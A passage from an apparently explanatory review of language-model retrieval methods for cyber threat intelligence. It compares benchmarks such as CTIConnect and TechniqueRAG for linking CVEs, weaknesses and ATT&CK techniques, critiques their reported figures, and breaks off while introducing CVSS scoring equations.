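| All seven CortexCTI tools | 0.764 |
| All seven tools and written instructions for the task | 0.923 |

The search tools added less than 3 points, while the tools for opening records and following links added another 21. The model could usually find the right record by itself. When it used shell commands on the larger main test, it failed to find the record in only 24% of its wrong answers. In another 47%, it found the record but didn't pick out the identifier it needed. In one case, it found the right CVE with its first search, then switched to an unrelated one and answered CWE-345. With the CortexCTI tools, it followed the link in the original record and correctly answered CWE-290.

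Letting the model choose its lookups did not help by itself. Ordinary RAG, with a fixed search, scored 0.699 on the same questions, well above the model with shell commands. A fixed pipeline designed for this kind of question scored 0.926, about the same as the full CortexCTI system. The benefit of CortexCTI is that the same system can also handle other kinds of question, such as summarising a campaign from several reports, taking 7 seconds and costing 2.6 cents on average.

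Good tools can also make up for a weaker model. Over all nine tasks in the main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.743 with CortexCTI, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.609 with shell commands. Cheng and colleagues haven't tested the best models of late 2026, which might need less help with raw files.

Searching in practice is also harder than this test. The test collection held only 3,011 CVEs, less than 1% of the number in Ampel and Samtani's collection, so there were far fewer similar records to confuse. Many of the answers were also links that the catalogues already recorded. The tool has no such link to follow when analysts have not yet connected a new CVE to its weakness.

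Live web search could fill some of these gaps, but there is less evidence for it. MITRE-SAGE includes web search but doesn't measure its effect. Zhou and colleagues warn that search engines may return outdated pages or pages that attackers have pushed up the rankings, and that even online vulnerability databases can be out of date. Cheng and colleagues point out that an empty result may mean only that the collection hasn't been updated yet, so a model shouldn't report it as evidence that there is no threat.

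## Translating between reports and security catalogues

Threat reports often describe what an attacker did without giving an exact catalogue number, which is the best clue for finding the matching entry. For example, a report may say that an attacker "harvested credentials from memory". The matching ATT&CK entry is T1003.001, LSASS Memory, named after the Windows process that holds users' login details. The two share only the word "memory", so a keyword search has little to match. An embedding search should do better, but it still has to connect a general phrase with a specific Windows process.

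Attackers' names cause similar trouble because security companies invent their own. One company calls a group of Russian state hackers APT29, another calls it Cozy Bear, and a third calls it Nobelium. A search for APT29 can easily miss reports that use the other names.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues tested ways of closing this vocabulary gap in *CTIConnect*, a set of 1,860 questions that they presented at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2026. Their earlier version, *CTIArena* (October 2025), had 691 questions and gives more detail on some points. The questions cover nine tasks in three groups:

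| Group | What the model has to do | Example question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking | Go from a CVE to its weakness type, from a weakness to a CVE or an attack pattern, or from an attack pattern to an ATT&CK technique | Which CWE is the root cause of CVE-2025-52988? | CWE-78 |
| Attribution | Name the ATT&CK technique or the CWE weakness that a passage describes | Attackers encrypted files and gave them the extension ".cuba". Which technique is this? | T1486, Data Encrypted for Impact |
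| Synthesis | Combine several reports into an account of a group, a malware family or a campaign | Which regions and industries did the Silent Skimming campaign target? | Asia-Pacific and the Americas; online shops and payment servers |

Ten models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5, answered the questions in up to three settings: closed-book, with plain RAG (an embedding search on the unchanged question), and with a search method designed for each group of tasks. The main results cover a subset of 691 questions. Three of the models also answered the full set and scored 1 to 3.5 percentage points lower on it.

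### Rewriting, splitting and resolving aliases

To link a question to a catalogue entry, the model first rewrites the question in the catalogue's terms. For example, one question describes a flaw in a Python library that lets attackers discover valid usernames by timing the server's responses. The model turns this into phrases such as "observable discrepancy" and "information disclosure", and a search with those phrases finds CWE-203, Observable Discrepancy.

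The rewritten query in this example contains the exact name of the right entry, so the model needed the search only to find the number. This is a sensible division of work because names are easier to recall than numbers, but it requires a model that can produce the catalogue's terms. The answer key is also strict, since CWE-208, a narrower entry for timing differences, would count as wrong even though it fits this flaw at least as well.

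For attribution, the model splits a passage into single behaviours, rewrites each one in catalogue terms and searches for each separately. One test passage describes attackers who probably exploited a flaw in an Iraqi government web server, which let them install a web shell. An embedding of the whole passage mixes the two actions. Splitting it would produce one search for exploiting a public-facing application (T1190) and another for installing a web shell (T1505.003), although the answer key contains only T1190.

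For synthesis, the system looks for reports that mention the same groups, malware and vulnerabilities:

1. Before any question arrives, a model reads each of 321 reports and extracts the named entities.
2. A program replaces known aliases with one standard name, using a dictionary of group names from MITRE, so that Cozy Bear becomes APT29.
3. When a question comes with a report, the program extracts and standardises that report's entities too.
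4. It ranks the other reports by the entities they share with this one. The ranking uses BM25, so a rare name counts for more than a common one.

The extraction in step 1 uses the tool from *CTINexus* by Cheng, Bajaber and colleagues. The tool adds similar solved examples to the prompt and asks a model for statements such as "Akira drops payload files". It then merges different names for the same thing, such as "the Trojan" and "the ransomware Trojan", and predicts links that the text only implies. On 150 reports, its F1 was 0.88 for extracting statements and nearly 1 for merging names.

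The result is a graph of entities and the relations between them, but CTIConnect's ranking uses only the entity names. Extracting the entities from all 321 reports cost about $24 with GPT-4o, or 7 cents per report. Using GPT-4o mini cut the cost to $1.40 and lowered the synthesis scores by only 1.6 points on average.

CTINexus merges names by similarity of meaning, which won't reveal that APT29 and Cozy Bear are the same group. The dictionary can, but only for published aliases. Two names may also overlap without meaning exactly the same thing. The answer to one CTIArena question treats APT35 as another name for APT42, although Mandiant, which coined both names, described them as separate groups in 2022.

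Cheng and colleagues illustrate the benefit with Magniber, a family of ransomware. Starting from a March 2023 Google report, their method found a 2017 report on Magniber attacks in South Korea and a 2021 report on its use of a Windows flaw called PrintNightmare. The three reports show the same malware in use for six years with changing methods of attack. Plain RAG missed the two older reports. However, all three reports probably contain the name Magniber, so a keyword search might have found the older two. None of the general search methods in the comparison used keywords.

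### Large gains for linking, small ones elsewhere

The table gives average F1 for the ten models. For synthesis, a language model calculates the score by comparing the claims in each answer with a reference answer.

| Task | Closed-book | Plain RAG | Tailored method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE to weakness | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Weakness to CVE | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Attack pattern to technique | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
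| Weakness to attack pattern | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Passage to technique | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Passage to weakness | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Account of a campaign | – | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Profile of a group | – | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| History of a malware family | – | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Across the four linking tasks, the average rises from about 4.5% closed-book to 65% with plain RAG and 97% with the tailored method. The tailored methods add much less to the other groups, about 4 points for attribution and 7 for synthesis.

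The synthesis tasks have no closed-book scores, because Cheng and colleagues considered the extra reports essential. The results therefore compare two ways of searching but don't show how much the retrieved reports add to what a model already knows about a famous group such as APT29.

Cheng and colleagues measured the vocabulary gap as the difference between the question's similarity to the right entry and its similarity to the top search result. The difference averaged 0.06 for linking, 0.31 for attribution and 0.43 for synthesis. On average, the right entry ranked 4.2 for linking, 6.5 for attribution and 9.2 for synthesis, but a typical system passes only the top five results to the model.

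The tailored methods helped most with linking, where the vocabulary gap is smallest, which suggests that vocabulary is not the main obstacle. Cheng and colleagues explain that plain RAG usually finds the right entry for a linking question but also returns others that are nearly identical, such as CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write) and CWE-125 (out-of-bounds read). Rewriting the question, they say, then moves the right entry to the top. This is plausible, but the catalogue records suggest another explanation.

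### Records that already contain the answer

The sample records in the CTIConnect paper already contain the links that the questions ask for. The record for CVE-2024-21762 has a field listing CWE-787, the record for CWE-787 lists CAPEC-100, and the record for CAPEC-100 lists the technique T1203. A model that receives these records only has to copy the right field. The paper doesn't describe removing these fields before the test.

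In CTIArena, a program looked up the number in the question and pasted the official record into the prompt, using a template with a line for "Related CWEs". Every model then scored between 0.89 and 1.00 on all four linking tasks. CTIArena didn't test plain RAG on these tasks, on the grounds that a look-up made embedding search unnecessary.

Copying a recorded link is still useful, and analysts do it often, but a simple database query could do it without a language model. Copying also doesn't show that a model can work out a link nobody has recorded. The username example suggests that rewriting could help with unrecorded links, but a fair test would require deleting the link fields first.

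Links presented as official are also worth checking. CTIArena cites the link between SQL injection (CAPEC-66) and T1190 as a published example, but MITRE's page doesn't list it.

The very low closed-book scores are also misleading. CTIArena's closed-book prompt for linking a CVE to a weakness gives only the CVE number, without describing the flaw. A model that could classify the flaw from a description would still fail unless it had memorised which weakness is linked to that number. When the task is instead to name a CVE for a given weakness, most questions have many right answers. The catalogues record over 200,000 links between CVEs and about 900 weakness types, or more than 200 per type on average. Only one CVE is marked correct, so a model that names another valid example gets no credit.

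The plain RAG scores for linking are also uncertain. To check that the results hold over time, Cheng and colleagues split the questions for six tasks into older and newer halves. They don't name the model they used, but the scores for four of the tasks match GPT-4o's in the main results. For the other two, linking CVEs to weaknesses and weaknesses to CVEs, plain RAG scores 0.99 and 1.00 overall, compared with 0.69 and 0.63 for GPT-4o in the main results. If the higher scores are right, plain RAG was already nearly perfect on these two tasks, and rewriting could improve them very little.

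It is also unclear how the tailored search for linking works, because the paper says it uses embeddings alone, while the CTIConnect website describes a mixture of semantic and exact matching. If the method also matches numbers exactly, as Borah and colleagues' did, some of its gain may come from exact matching rather than from rewriting.

### Reranking and searching again

Cheng and colleagues also tried two general improvements to plain RAG, with GPT-4o answering the questions. In one, a second model reranked the top 50 results. In the other, GPT-4o refined its query for up to three rounds of searching.

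| Group | Plain RAG | Reranking | Repeated search | Tailored method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking | 0.677 | 0.708 | 0.732 | 0.977 |
| Attribution | 0.610 | 0.623 | 0.635 | 0.655 |
| Synthesis | 0.533 | 0.542 | 0.553 | 0.573 |

They conclude that general methods close only a small fraction of the gap between plain RAG and the tailored methods. That is true for linking, where repeated search gained 5.5 of a possible 30 points, but it gained 2.5 of 4.5 points for attribution and 2 of 4 for synthesis. For those two tasks, a team could get about half the benefit from a method that requires no knowledge of security catalogues.

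### When plain RAG made GPT-5 worse

Plain RAG lowered GPT-5's score for naming the technique in a passage from 0.83 to 0.74, while the tailored method raised it to 0.90. Cheng and colleagues use the drop to show that poor retrieval can be worse than no retrieval.

The scores probably belong to the other attribution task, naming weaknesses. GPT-5's scores of 0.825, 0.742 and 0.900 correspond to 99, 89 and 108 right answers out of 120. All ten models' scores in the techniques column are multiples of 1/120, and all those in the weakness column are multiples of 1/50. But CTIArena, where the same scores first appeared, had 120 questions on weaknesses and only 50 on techniques. Its summary table also has the two columns the other way round. According to the paper's text, Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, lost 12 points on techniques when it used splitting, but that loss appears in the weakness column.

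Whichever task these results came from, plain RAG barely changed the average score. Six of the ten models did worse with it than without it, but most of the losses were small. GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right, which could be partly chance. The weakest model, Llama 3 8B, went from 16 right answers to 33. Compared with a strong model, one that knows little has more to gain from a rough search and fewer right answers for the search results to displace.

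In one example from CTIArena, a passage described a system that relied on a single form of authentication, which is CWE-308. The search returned text about password policies, which resembled the passage but concerned a different weakness. Models including Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered CWE-521 (weak password requirements) or CWE-307 (no limit on login attempts). Cheng and colleagues found this problem in about 8% of the weakness questions.

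The KDD paper also reports that splitting passages raised precision in attribution from 34.2% to 71.8%. This is hard to reconcile with the average F1, which rose only from 0.54 to 0.58 over the two tasks. Even with perfect recall, a precision of 34.2% can't give an F1 above 0.51:

F1 = 2 × 0.342 × 1 / (0.342 + 1) ≈ 0.51

The precision figures therefore can't describe the same set of answers as the average F1. They might come from one model or a selection of questions, but the paper gives no explanation. They also differ from the precision of the search results, which CTIArena reports as 10% and 18% for plain RAG on the two tasks, and 31% and 33% with splitting.

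The average gain of 4 points is the safer figure, but the results behind it vary. On the larger set of questions, splitting beat plain RAG for all ten models. On the set of 50, it helped five models and hurt the other five. The model has to do the splitting itself, and CTIArena reports that smaller models often split a passage wrongly and then searched for the wrong things.

### How strong and weak models use evidence

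A model can answer incorrectly even when the search returns the right evidence. Cheng and colleagues selected 100 cases and scored the answers separately according to whether the search had returned the right evidence. When it had, the strong models (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) scored 89%, a middle group that included GPT-4o scored 76%, and the weak models (Llama 3 8B, Phi-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku) scored 61%. When the evidence was wrong, GPT-5 scored 42% and Llama 3 8B scored 18%.

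The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the 100 cases, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole test. But the pattern fits CTIArena's error analysis. In about 15% of the errors on weakness questions, the model had the right entry in its prompt but answered with something else. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, repeatedly answered CWE-451 when the retrieved text correctly supported CWE-807.

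Strong models can do well despite poor retrieval because they remember much of the catalogue. In CTIArena, plain RAG retrieved only 28% of the right entries for one attribution task and 64% for the other. GPT-5 answered 74% and 60% of the questions correctly, so it must have got a good number of them from memory. (The KDD paper says that plain search found the right evidence for 79% of attribution questions, and doesn't explain the difference.)

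Answers from memory can also look better supported than they are. In 3% of all answers, and 7% of GPT-4o's, the model gave the right answer and cited the retrieved material, although that material didn't contain the right entry. An analyst who trusted the citation would have been misled about where the answer came from.

Cheng and colleagues argue that better retrieval helps weak models most. They report that tailored retrieval improved weak models by 36 points over plain RAG and strong models by 25, and conclude that a weak model with tailored retrieval nearly matches a strong model with plain RAG. They suggest that teams with limited resources invest in retrieval before paying for a larger model.

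That advice may be right for linking, where the answer is often in the record, but the attribution scores are evidence against it. Averaged over the two tasks, the strong models' score rose from 0.65 with plain RAG to 0.76 with the tailored method, while the weak models' score rose from 0.39 to 0.41. Even with no added material, the strong models scored 0.66, far above the weak models with the best retrieval.

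Comparing larger and smaller models from the same companies supports this. The larger model scored an average of 19 points higher on attribution, but only about 3 points higher on linking and on synthesis. A small model can copy a link from a record, but recognising a technique in an analyst's prose seems to require knowledge of the model's own, both to write a good search query and to choose among the results.

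### GPT-4 as the judge

The synthesis answers are free text, so Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare each claim in an answer with a reference answer. They tested this judge on 115 claims that three experts had also scored. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.93 among the experts and 0.85 between GPT-4 and the experts' consensus. GPT-4 judged the claims five times and gave the same verdict every time on 108 of them.

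They also checked whether GPT-4 favoured models from its own family. On average, it scored GPT models 0.021 higher than the experts did, and other models 0.008 higher. The small gap is reassuring, but a difference of 0.02 is about two claims out of 115, so the check could miss a modest bias.

These results suggest that GPT-4 is a good enough judge to detect the benefit of resolving aliases. The method raised the average synthesis score by 7 points and beat plain RAG in 25 of 30 comparisons, which random mistakes by the judge are unlikely to explain. GPT-4 is less useful for ranking models that are only a point or two apart.

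It is unclear, however, which judge produced the scores. CTIArena names GPT-5 as the judge, with people checking its work, but all 60 of its synthesis scores match those in the KDD paper after rounding. Two different judges would almost never agree that closely. If the scores came from GPT-5, then the tests of GPT-4 don't establish their reliability, and GPT-5 was grading its own answers as well as other models'.

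Even a perfect judge would only measure agreement with the reference answers, some of which are questionable. One question in CTIArena asks for the malware variants mentioned in a set of reports. The reference answer lists LockBit, CL0P and seven other names, although different gangs developed LockBit and CL0P. A model that listed only variants of one family would lose marks.

Another question concerns the most notable new capability in later variants of the malware used by the gang behind the MOVEit thefts. The reference answer is that the gang began to publish stolen data through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. An analyst might reasonably choose the attack on MOVEit instead, especially since BitTorrent is a way to distribute the data, not a feature of the malware.

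## Naming attack techniques with retrieved descriptions

Windows programs load shared code from files called DLLs, searching folders for each file in a fixed order. An attacker can get a trusted program to run a malicious file by giving it the right name and putting it in a folder that is searched early. ATT&CK records one case in a single sentence: "Threat Group-3390 has performed DLL search order hijacking to execute their payload."

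Fayyazi, Taghdimi and Yang (2024), in *Advancing TTP Analysis*, use this sentence to show why ATT&CK labels are hard to assign. The technique is easy to identify because the sentence names it, but the tactics are harder. The wording suggests Execution, while ATT&CK lists Persistence, Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion. Those three apply because the malicious file runs again whenever the program starts, gets the program's privileges, and hides behind a trusted name, but a reader has to know this already because the sentence doesn't mention it.

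### Several right answers

Many sentences in threat reports describe more than one technique. For *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports, choosing from 211 techniques. Of the 1,281 sentences that described any technique, 40% described at least two, and one described nine. One example sentence describes a macro dropping a script, which starts PowerShell to download another module. Its correct labels are T1059 (running commands) and T1105 (bringing in tools from outside).

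Experts also disagree about the labels. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Semantic Ambiguity*, give the example of an attacker who "acquired administrative credentials from the server". One analyst might choose T1003, for dumping passwords from the operating system, and another T1552, for finding them stored insecurely. In one dataset they cite, two annotators' labels for the same documents matched with an F1 of only 0.54. In a comparison they also cite, three security vendors' products had no technique label in common for 51% of the malicious items that all three detected. Ryan's two annotators reached an average kappa of 0.68 only after going back over 981 sentences, and agreement was still below 0.7 for 49 of the 114 techniques they used.

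A model as good as a second expert would therefore still score well below 1. Some of the answers marked wrong will also be correct. *TechniqueRAG* (Lekssays, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) includes a sentence about attackers who used UltraVNC, a remote-control program, to connect to an unusual port. The model answered with the technique for remote control through VNC, which is correct, but was marked wrong because the answer key lists only the use of an unusual port.

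### The exact page and similar pages

Fayyazi and colleagues tested whether ATT&CK's pages would help the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 name the tactics. They used 9,532 procedure examples, which is ATT&CK's term for sentences like the one about Threat Group-3390. This task was easier than naming techniques because the model had only 14 tactics to choose from.

| Material in the prompt | F1 |
|---|---|
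| None | 0.60 |
| Text from the pages of the three most similar procedures | 0.68 |
| Text from the exact page that contains the sentence | 0.95 |

As with the linking questions in CTIConnect, the 0.95 score mostly measures copying, because ATT&CK's page for a technique names its tactics. An analyst with a new report must first find the right page, which is most of the work.

The F1 of 0.68 also depends on retrieving the exact page. Each page collects many procedures that use the same technique, so a search for similar procedures often retrieves the sentence's own page. This happened for 4,115 of the 9,532 sentences (43%). F1 was 0.88 on those sentences and 0.52 on the other 5,417. The whole gain over the plain prompt therefore came from sentences whose own page was retrieved.

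That is partly realistic, since a new attack that uses a known technique will often resemble earlier ones, and the search would then find a useful page. But in this test the page also contained the exact sentence the model had to label.

Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that irrelevant pages distracted GPT-3.5, because it scored 0.52 with them and 0.60 with no pages. They may be right, but the 0.60 is an average over all the sentences, and the 5,417 with no close match could be harder than the rest. To show that the pages did harm, they would need the model's score on those same sentences without any pages.

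### TechniqueRAG

Lekssays and colleagues went on to the harder task of naming techniques and sub-techniques. Despite its name, TechniqueRAG retrieves solved examples (sentences with the labels that experts gave them) instead of ATT&CK's descriptions. It works like this:

1. A BM25 keyword search finds the 40 labelled sentences most similar to the new one.
2. DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, reranks them. Its prompt tells it to break the new sentence into attack steps, consider several techniques for each, and then compare sub-techniques. For malware that contacts its command server "using custom encoding", it should consider both the contact (T1071) and the encoding (T1027).
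3. The top three examples go into a prompt with the new sentence.
4. Ministral 8B, a small model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same labelled sentences, writes the labels.

They tested it on three datasets. TRAM comes from a MITRE project for labelling threat reports. Procedures consists of ATT&CK's own procedure examples, and Expert consists of sentences, most with several labels, from security companies' reports. The table gives F1 for techniques, ignoring sub-techniques. NCE is an earlier system trained to match sentences with techniques.

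| Method | TRAM | Procedures | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, nothing added | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Ministral 8B with retrieved examples | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| TechniqueRAG (the same, fine-tuned) | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o, nothing added | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved examples | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| NCE | 0.84 | 0.82 | – |

Retrieved examples improved both models' results on every dataset. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, gained the most (27 to 54 percentage points), and fine-tuning it added another 11 to 26. On Expert, the most realistic dataset, the fine-tuned model with retrieved examples performed as well as GPT-4o did with the same examples.

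In the paper's own table, TechniqueRAG's F1 scores average 72% and those of GPT-4o with retrieval average 64%, a lead of 8 points. The paper overstates this lead as 23 points, giving the averages as about 81% and 58%.

On Procedures, reranking raised the F1 of the top result from 0.33 with keyword search alone to 0.85. The procedure examples average about 13 words, which leaves a keyword search little to match. On TRAM, reranking lowered the score slightly, from 0.66 to 0.63.

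TechniqueRAG's main weakness is that it gives too few labels. On the Expert dataset, 75% of its labels were right, but it found only 38% of the correct ones. GPT-4o, given the same examples, found 56%, but only 47% of its labels were right. Lekssays and colleagues explain that most of their training sentences had a single label, so the model rarely gave more than two. A team that wants techniques to check against its defences might prefer GPT-4o's longer but less accurate list.

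The paper also says that the model can choose only from the retrieved candidates, which should prevent invented labels. But in the paper's worked example, the reranker returns three techniques and the model adds an irrelevant fourth, Web Protocols. The error analysis also mentions sub-technique numbers that don't exist.

### Choosing the tactic first

An analyst who reads about a program set to start at every boot may first think "persistence" and only then look for the technique. Morbiato, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Retrieval Augmented Generation for Adversarial Technique Annotation in Cyber Threat Intelligence*, built this order into H-TechniqueRAG, which they presented in April 2026:

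1. An embedding search compares the text with descriptions of the 14 tactics and keeps the closest three.
2. Within each of the three, the program picks up to 15 techniques. The score is 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × how common the technique is within that tactic, so phishing gets a head start over rarer ways of getting in.
3. A small neural network reranks the candidates.
4. If its highest confidence is below 0.3, the program gives up on the tactics and searches all the techniques.
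5. Llama 3 8B receives the candidates grouped by tactic and chooses among them.

Three tactics with 15 techniques each give at most 45 candidates. This is 77.5% fewer than a catalogue of 200, and it shortens the prompt from about 20,000 tokens to 4,500. Nearly all the narrowing comes from choosing the tactics, because with 200 techniques in the catalogue, the 14 tactics average only about 14 techniques each.

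Morbiato and colleagues compared the system with eight others, including TechniqueRAG. They trained on the first two datasets below and kept TRAM for testing.

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B, nothing added | TechniqueRAG | H-TechniqueRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-RCM (1,200 texts) | 0.452 | 0.683 | 0.721 |
| MITRE CTI (2,800 texts) | 0.428 | 0.660 | 0.698 |
| TRAM (450 texts) | – | 0.612 | 0.663 |

The gain over TechniqueRAG is 4 to 5 points. Time per text fell from 2.18 seconds to 0.82 seconds, and the number of language model calls fell from five to two.

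These comparisons may be unreliable for two reasons. First, Morbiato and colleagues attribute 200 candidates to TechniqueRAG, but its published design retrieves 40 sentences and shows the final model three. Second, when they removed the tactic step in their ablation but supposedly kept the other improvements, F1, ranking quality and time were all identical to TechniqueRAG's. Either the other improvements do nothing without the tactic step, or the row was copied. If the row was copied, the ablation doesn't show how much choosing the tactic first contributed.

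### The cost of a wrong tactic

Narrowing by tactic works only if the first step picks the right tactic. If the program is given a description of a planted DLL and picks Execution, Initial Access and Discovery, the 45 candidates won't include DLL hijacking, which belongs to none of these tactics. The model will then choose a plausible but wrong technique.

Morbiato and colleagues attribute 35% of the system's errors to wrong tactics, more than to any other cause. They say the full search in step 4 repairs 60% of these errors. But the search starts only when confidence is low, so it can't correct a wrong tactic that produces a confident match. Removing the search lowered F1 by only 0.6 points.

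The 35% is hard to reconcile with the report that the top three tactics include the right one more than 95% of the time. On CTI-RCM, the system missed 31% of the labels. If wrong tactics caused 35% of those misses, they made the system miss about 11% of all labels, but a search that fails less than 5% of the time shouldn't cause that many misses. The error count may include cases where the right tactic was in the prompt and Llama chose another.

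The design also assumes that every technique belongs to exactly one tactic, but DLL hijacking belongs to three. If the program lists it only under Persistence, it will be lost whenever the first step correctly identifies Privilege Escalation but misses Persistence. If it were listed under all three tactics, identifying any one of them would be enough to keep it.

### Whole reports and the full list

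Ryan and colleagues reported much less encouraging results in June 2026. Their test included 795 sentences that describe no technique, for which the correct answer was "none". They tried seven open models, from 8 billion to 236 billion parameters, and gave each the full list of 211 techniques. The best F1 was 0.22, from DeepSeek-V2.5. Adding solved examples, prompting for step-by-step reasoning and changing the temperature made no statistically significant difference.

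Retrieval helped more. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.32 when the prompt included the five most relevant passages from ATT&CK's documentation. Ryan and colleagues compare this with DeepSeek's 0.22 but acknowledge that the models differ. Llama's own scores without retrieval, between 0.16 and 0.21, are a fairer comparison. The exact gain is unknown because the only run without retrieval but with otherwise identical settings failed, but it is probably at least 0.10.

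Many of the errors came from matching single words. Llama answered Hijack Execution Flow for a sentence about avoiding detection rules "based around command line execution", which has no label in the answer key. Gemma 3 27B answered Data Staged, a technique for gathering stolen data before sending it out, for a sentence saying that attackers had "staged a ransomware binary" on each machine. An embedding search could make the same mistake and retrieve a description that seems to support the wrong answer.

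These were old models by 2026, and the researchers ran them in a compressed form that may have reduced their accuracy. But newer models also make many mistakes on sentences from real reports. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, with nothing added to the prompt, got 77% of ATT&CK's procedure examples right but only 48% of the Expert sentences. The procedure examples and their labels are public, so the answers may have been in GPT-5.2's training data.

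### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to do nothing but assign labels. On familiar data it often beats a prompted general model, as RoBERTa did with PowerShell scripts. In December 2024, Daniel, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Labeling NIDS Rules with MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, tested both on 973 rules for Snort, a program that raises an alert when network traffic matches a rule. The task was to name the technique behind each rule. On 180 test rules, F1 looked like this:

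| Material in the prompt | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Two solved examples | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| List of ATT&CK techniques | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| List and two examples | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The list of techniques helped far more than the examples did. But a support vector machine, a simple classifier from the 1990s, scored 0.87 using weighted word counts. Gemini wrote the code for it.

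The classifier was trained on 720 labelled rules, while the language models were given at most two. The classifier could therefore learn which label Snort's rule writers usually choose for a given kind of rule, which is partly a matter of convention. Daniel and colleagues also left techniques with fewer than five rules out of this test, because that is too few to train a classifier. On those 42 rare techniques, the prompted models scored between 0.20 and 0.23, which is poor but better than the 0.05 from always guessing the most common label.

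In a study at the University of Twente, *RAG-ATT&CK*, Schuurman (2025) reports that retrieval improved on the plain model but didn't match the best existing methods. The test used 5,089 sentences from TRAM and only 50 techniques. The scores are macro F1, which averages the F1 of each technique, so rare techniques count as much as common ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.04 with nothing retrieved and 0.19 when given the names and numbers of the ten most similar techniques. The best setup, which used the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.24. By comparison, Büchel, Paladini and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, got an F1 of up to 0.71 on TRAM data with RoBERTa, according to Ryan and colleagues.

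Part of the gain from retrieval in Schuurman's test may come simply from putting each technique's name next to its number, which prevents naming errors. Without retrieval, the model often gave the wrong name for a number. It labeled T1190, which is Exploit Public-Facing Application, as "Automated Collection", and all of the first ten predictions that Schuurman checked had the wrong name.

Adding more text to the prompt made the answers worse. In a later version of the system, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.17 with technique names alone. With full descriptions, it scored 0.07 and almost stopped naming techniques. The larger Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.15 to 0.11. Adding the sentences around the one to be labelled didn't help the smaller model either, although analysts rely on such context.

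The search also missed 20% of the right techniques, even though it retrieved ten out of only 50. Llama 3.1 8B with retrieval also gave far too many labels. It gave 25,641, while the published rates imply that the answer key has about 5,140.

### Unfamiliar reports

A trained classifier can lose its lead over prompted models when the text comes from a different source than its training data. Meng and colleagues trained the classifier TTPXHunter on ATT&CK's procedure examples, then tested it on more procedure examples and on the Expert sentences, which are three times as long on average. They compared it with prompted models, including Qwen3-32B with several kinds of retrieved material. The scores are macro F1.

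| Method | Procedures | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| TTPXHunter | 0.883 | 0.313 |
| GPT-5.2, nothing added | 0.592 | 0.347 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, nothing added | 0.638 | 0.339 |
| Qwen3-32B, nothing added | 0.158 | 0.111 |
| Qwen3-32B with definitions | 0.520 | 0.330 |
| Qwen3-32B with solved examples | 0.536 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-32B with written distinctions | 0.641 | 0.391 |

TTPXHunter lost 57 points and fell behind GPT-5.2, which had no training for the task and no added information in its prompt. TTPXHunter's drop looks less severe when measured by plain accuracy. It classified 44.7% of the Expert sentences correctly, compared with 47.6% for GPT-5.2 and 46.5% for the best version of Qwen. The classifier still does reasonably well on common techniques, and most of its decline comes from rare ones.

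Meng and colleagues created the written distinctions in the last row because ATT&CK's definitions describe each technique separately and seldom explain how to tell it from similar techniques. Retrieving those definitions can therefore leave the model with two descriptions that both fit. To produce the distinctions, the researchers had a language model read groups of similar labelled sentences and write down what separates them. Under one entry, malware that creates a startup item is T1547 if it changes the registry or a startup folder, and T1059 if it uses a script to set up the persistence. Entries average 56 words, compared with 177 for official definitions.

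Strong models also benefited. When Qwen checked GPT-5.2's answers against ten retrieved sets of distinctions, GPT-5.2's macro F1 rose by about 8 points on Procedures and 6 on Expert. TTPXHunter gained 7 points on Expert but lost 4 on Procedures, where its own answers were already better than the correction. The method needs training data, since the distinctions come from thousands of labelled procedure examples and reflect the conventions of the people who labelled them. The full version also takes three model calls per sentence instead of one.

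## Judging how severe a vulnerability is

Security teams usually start with the CVSS score when deciding which vulnerabilities to patch first. Demand for automatic scoring has grown now that analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) no longer score every vulnerability. A language model can get a score wrong because it lacks a fact about the flaw, doesn't know how analysts apply the scoring rules, or makes an arithmetic mistake. Adding text to the prompt can supply the facts and rules, and a few lines of code can do the arithmetic.

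### How the score is calculated

CVSS version 3.1 has eight base metrics. An analyst chooses a value for each, and a formula converts the values to numbers and combines them. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoSA*, set out the equations, which use these numbers:

| Metric | What it rates | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
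| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | The access an attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction | Whether another user has to do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage can reach beyond the vulnerable component's own area of authority | Unchanged or Changed |
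| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | The damage to each | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

When Scope is Unchanged, the equations are:

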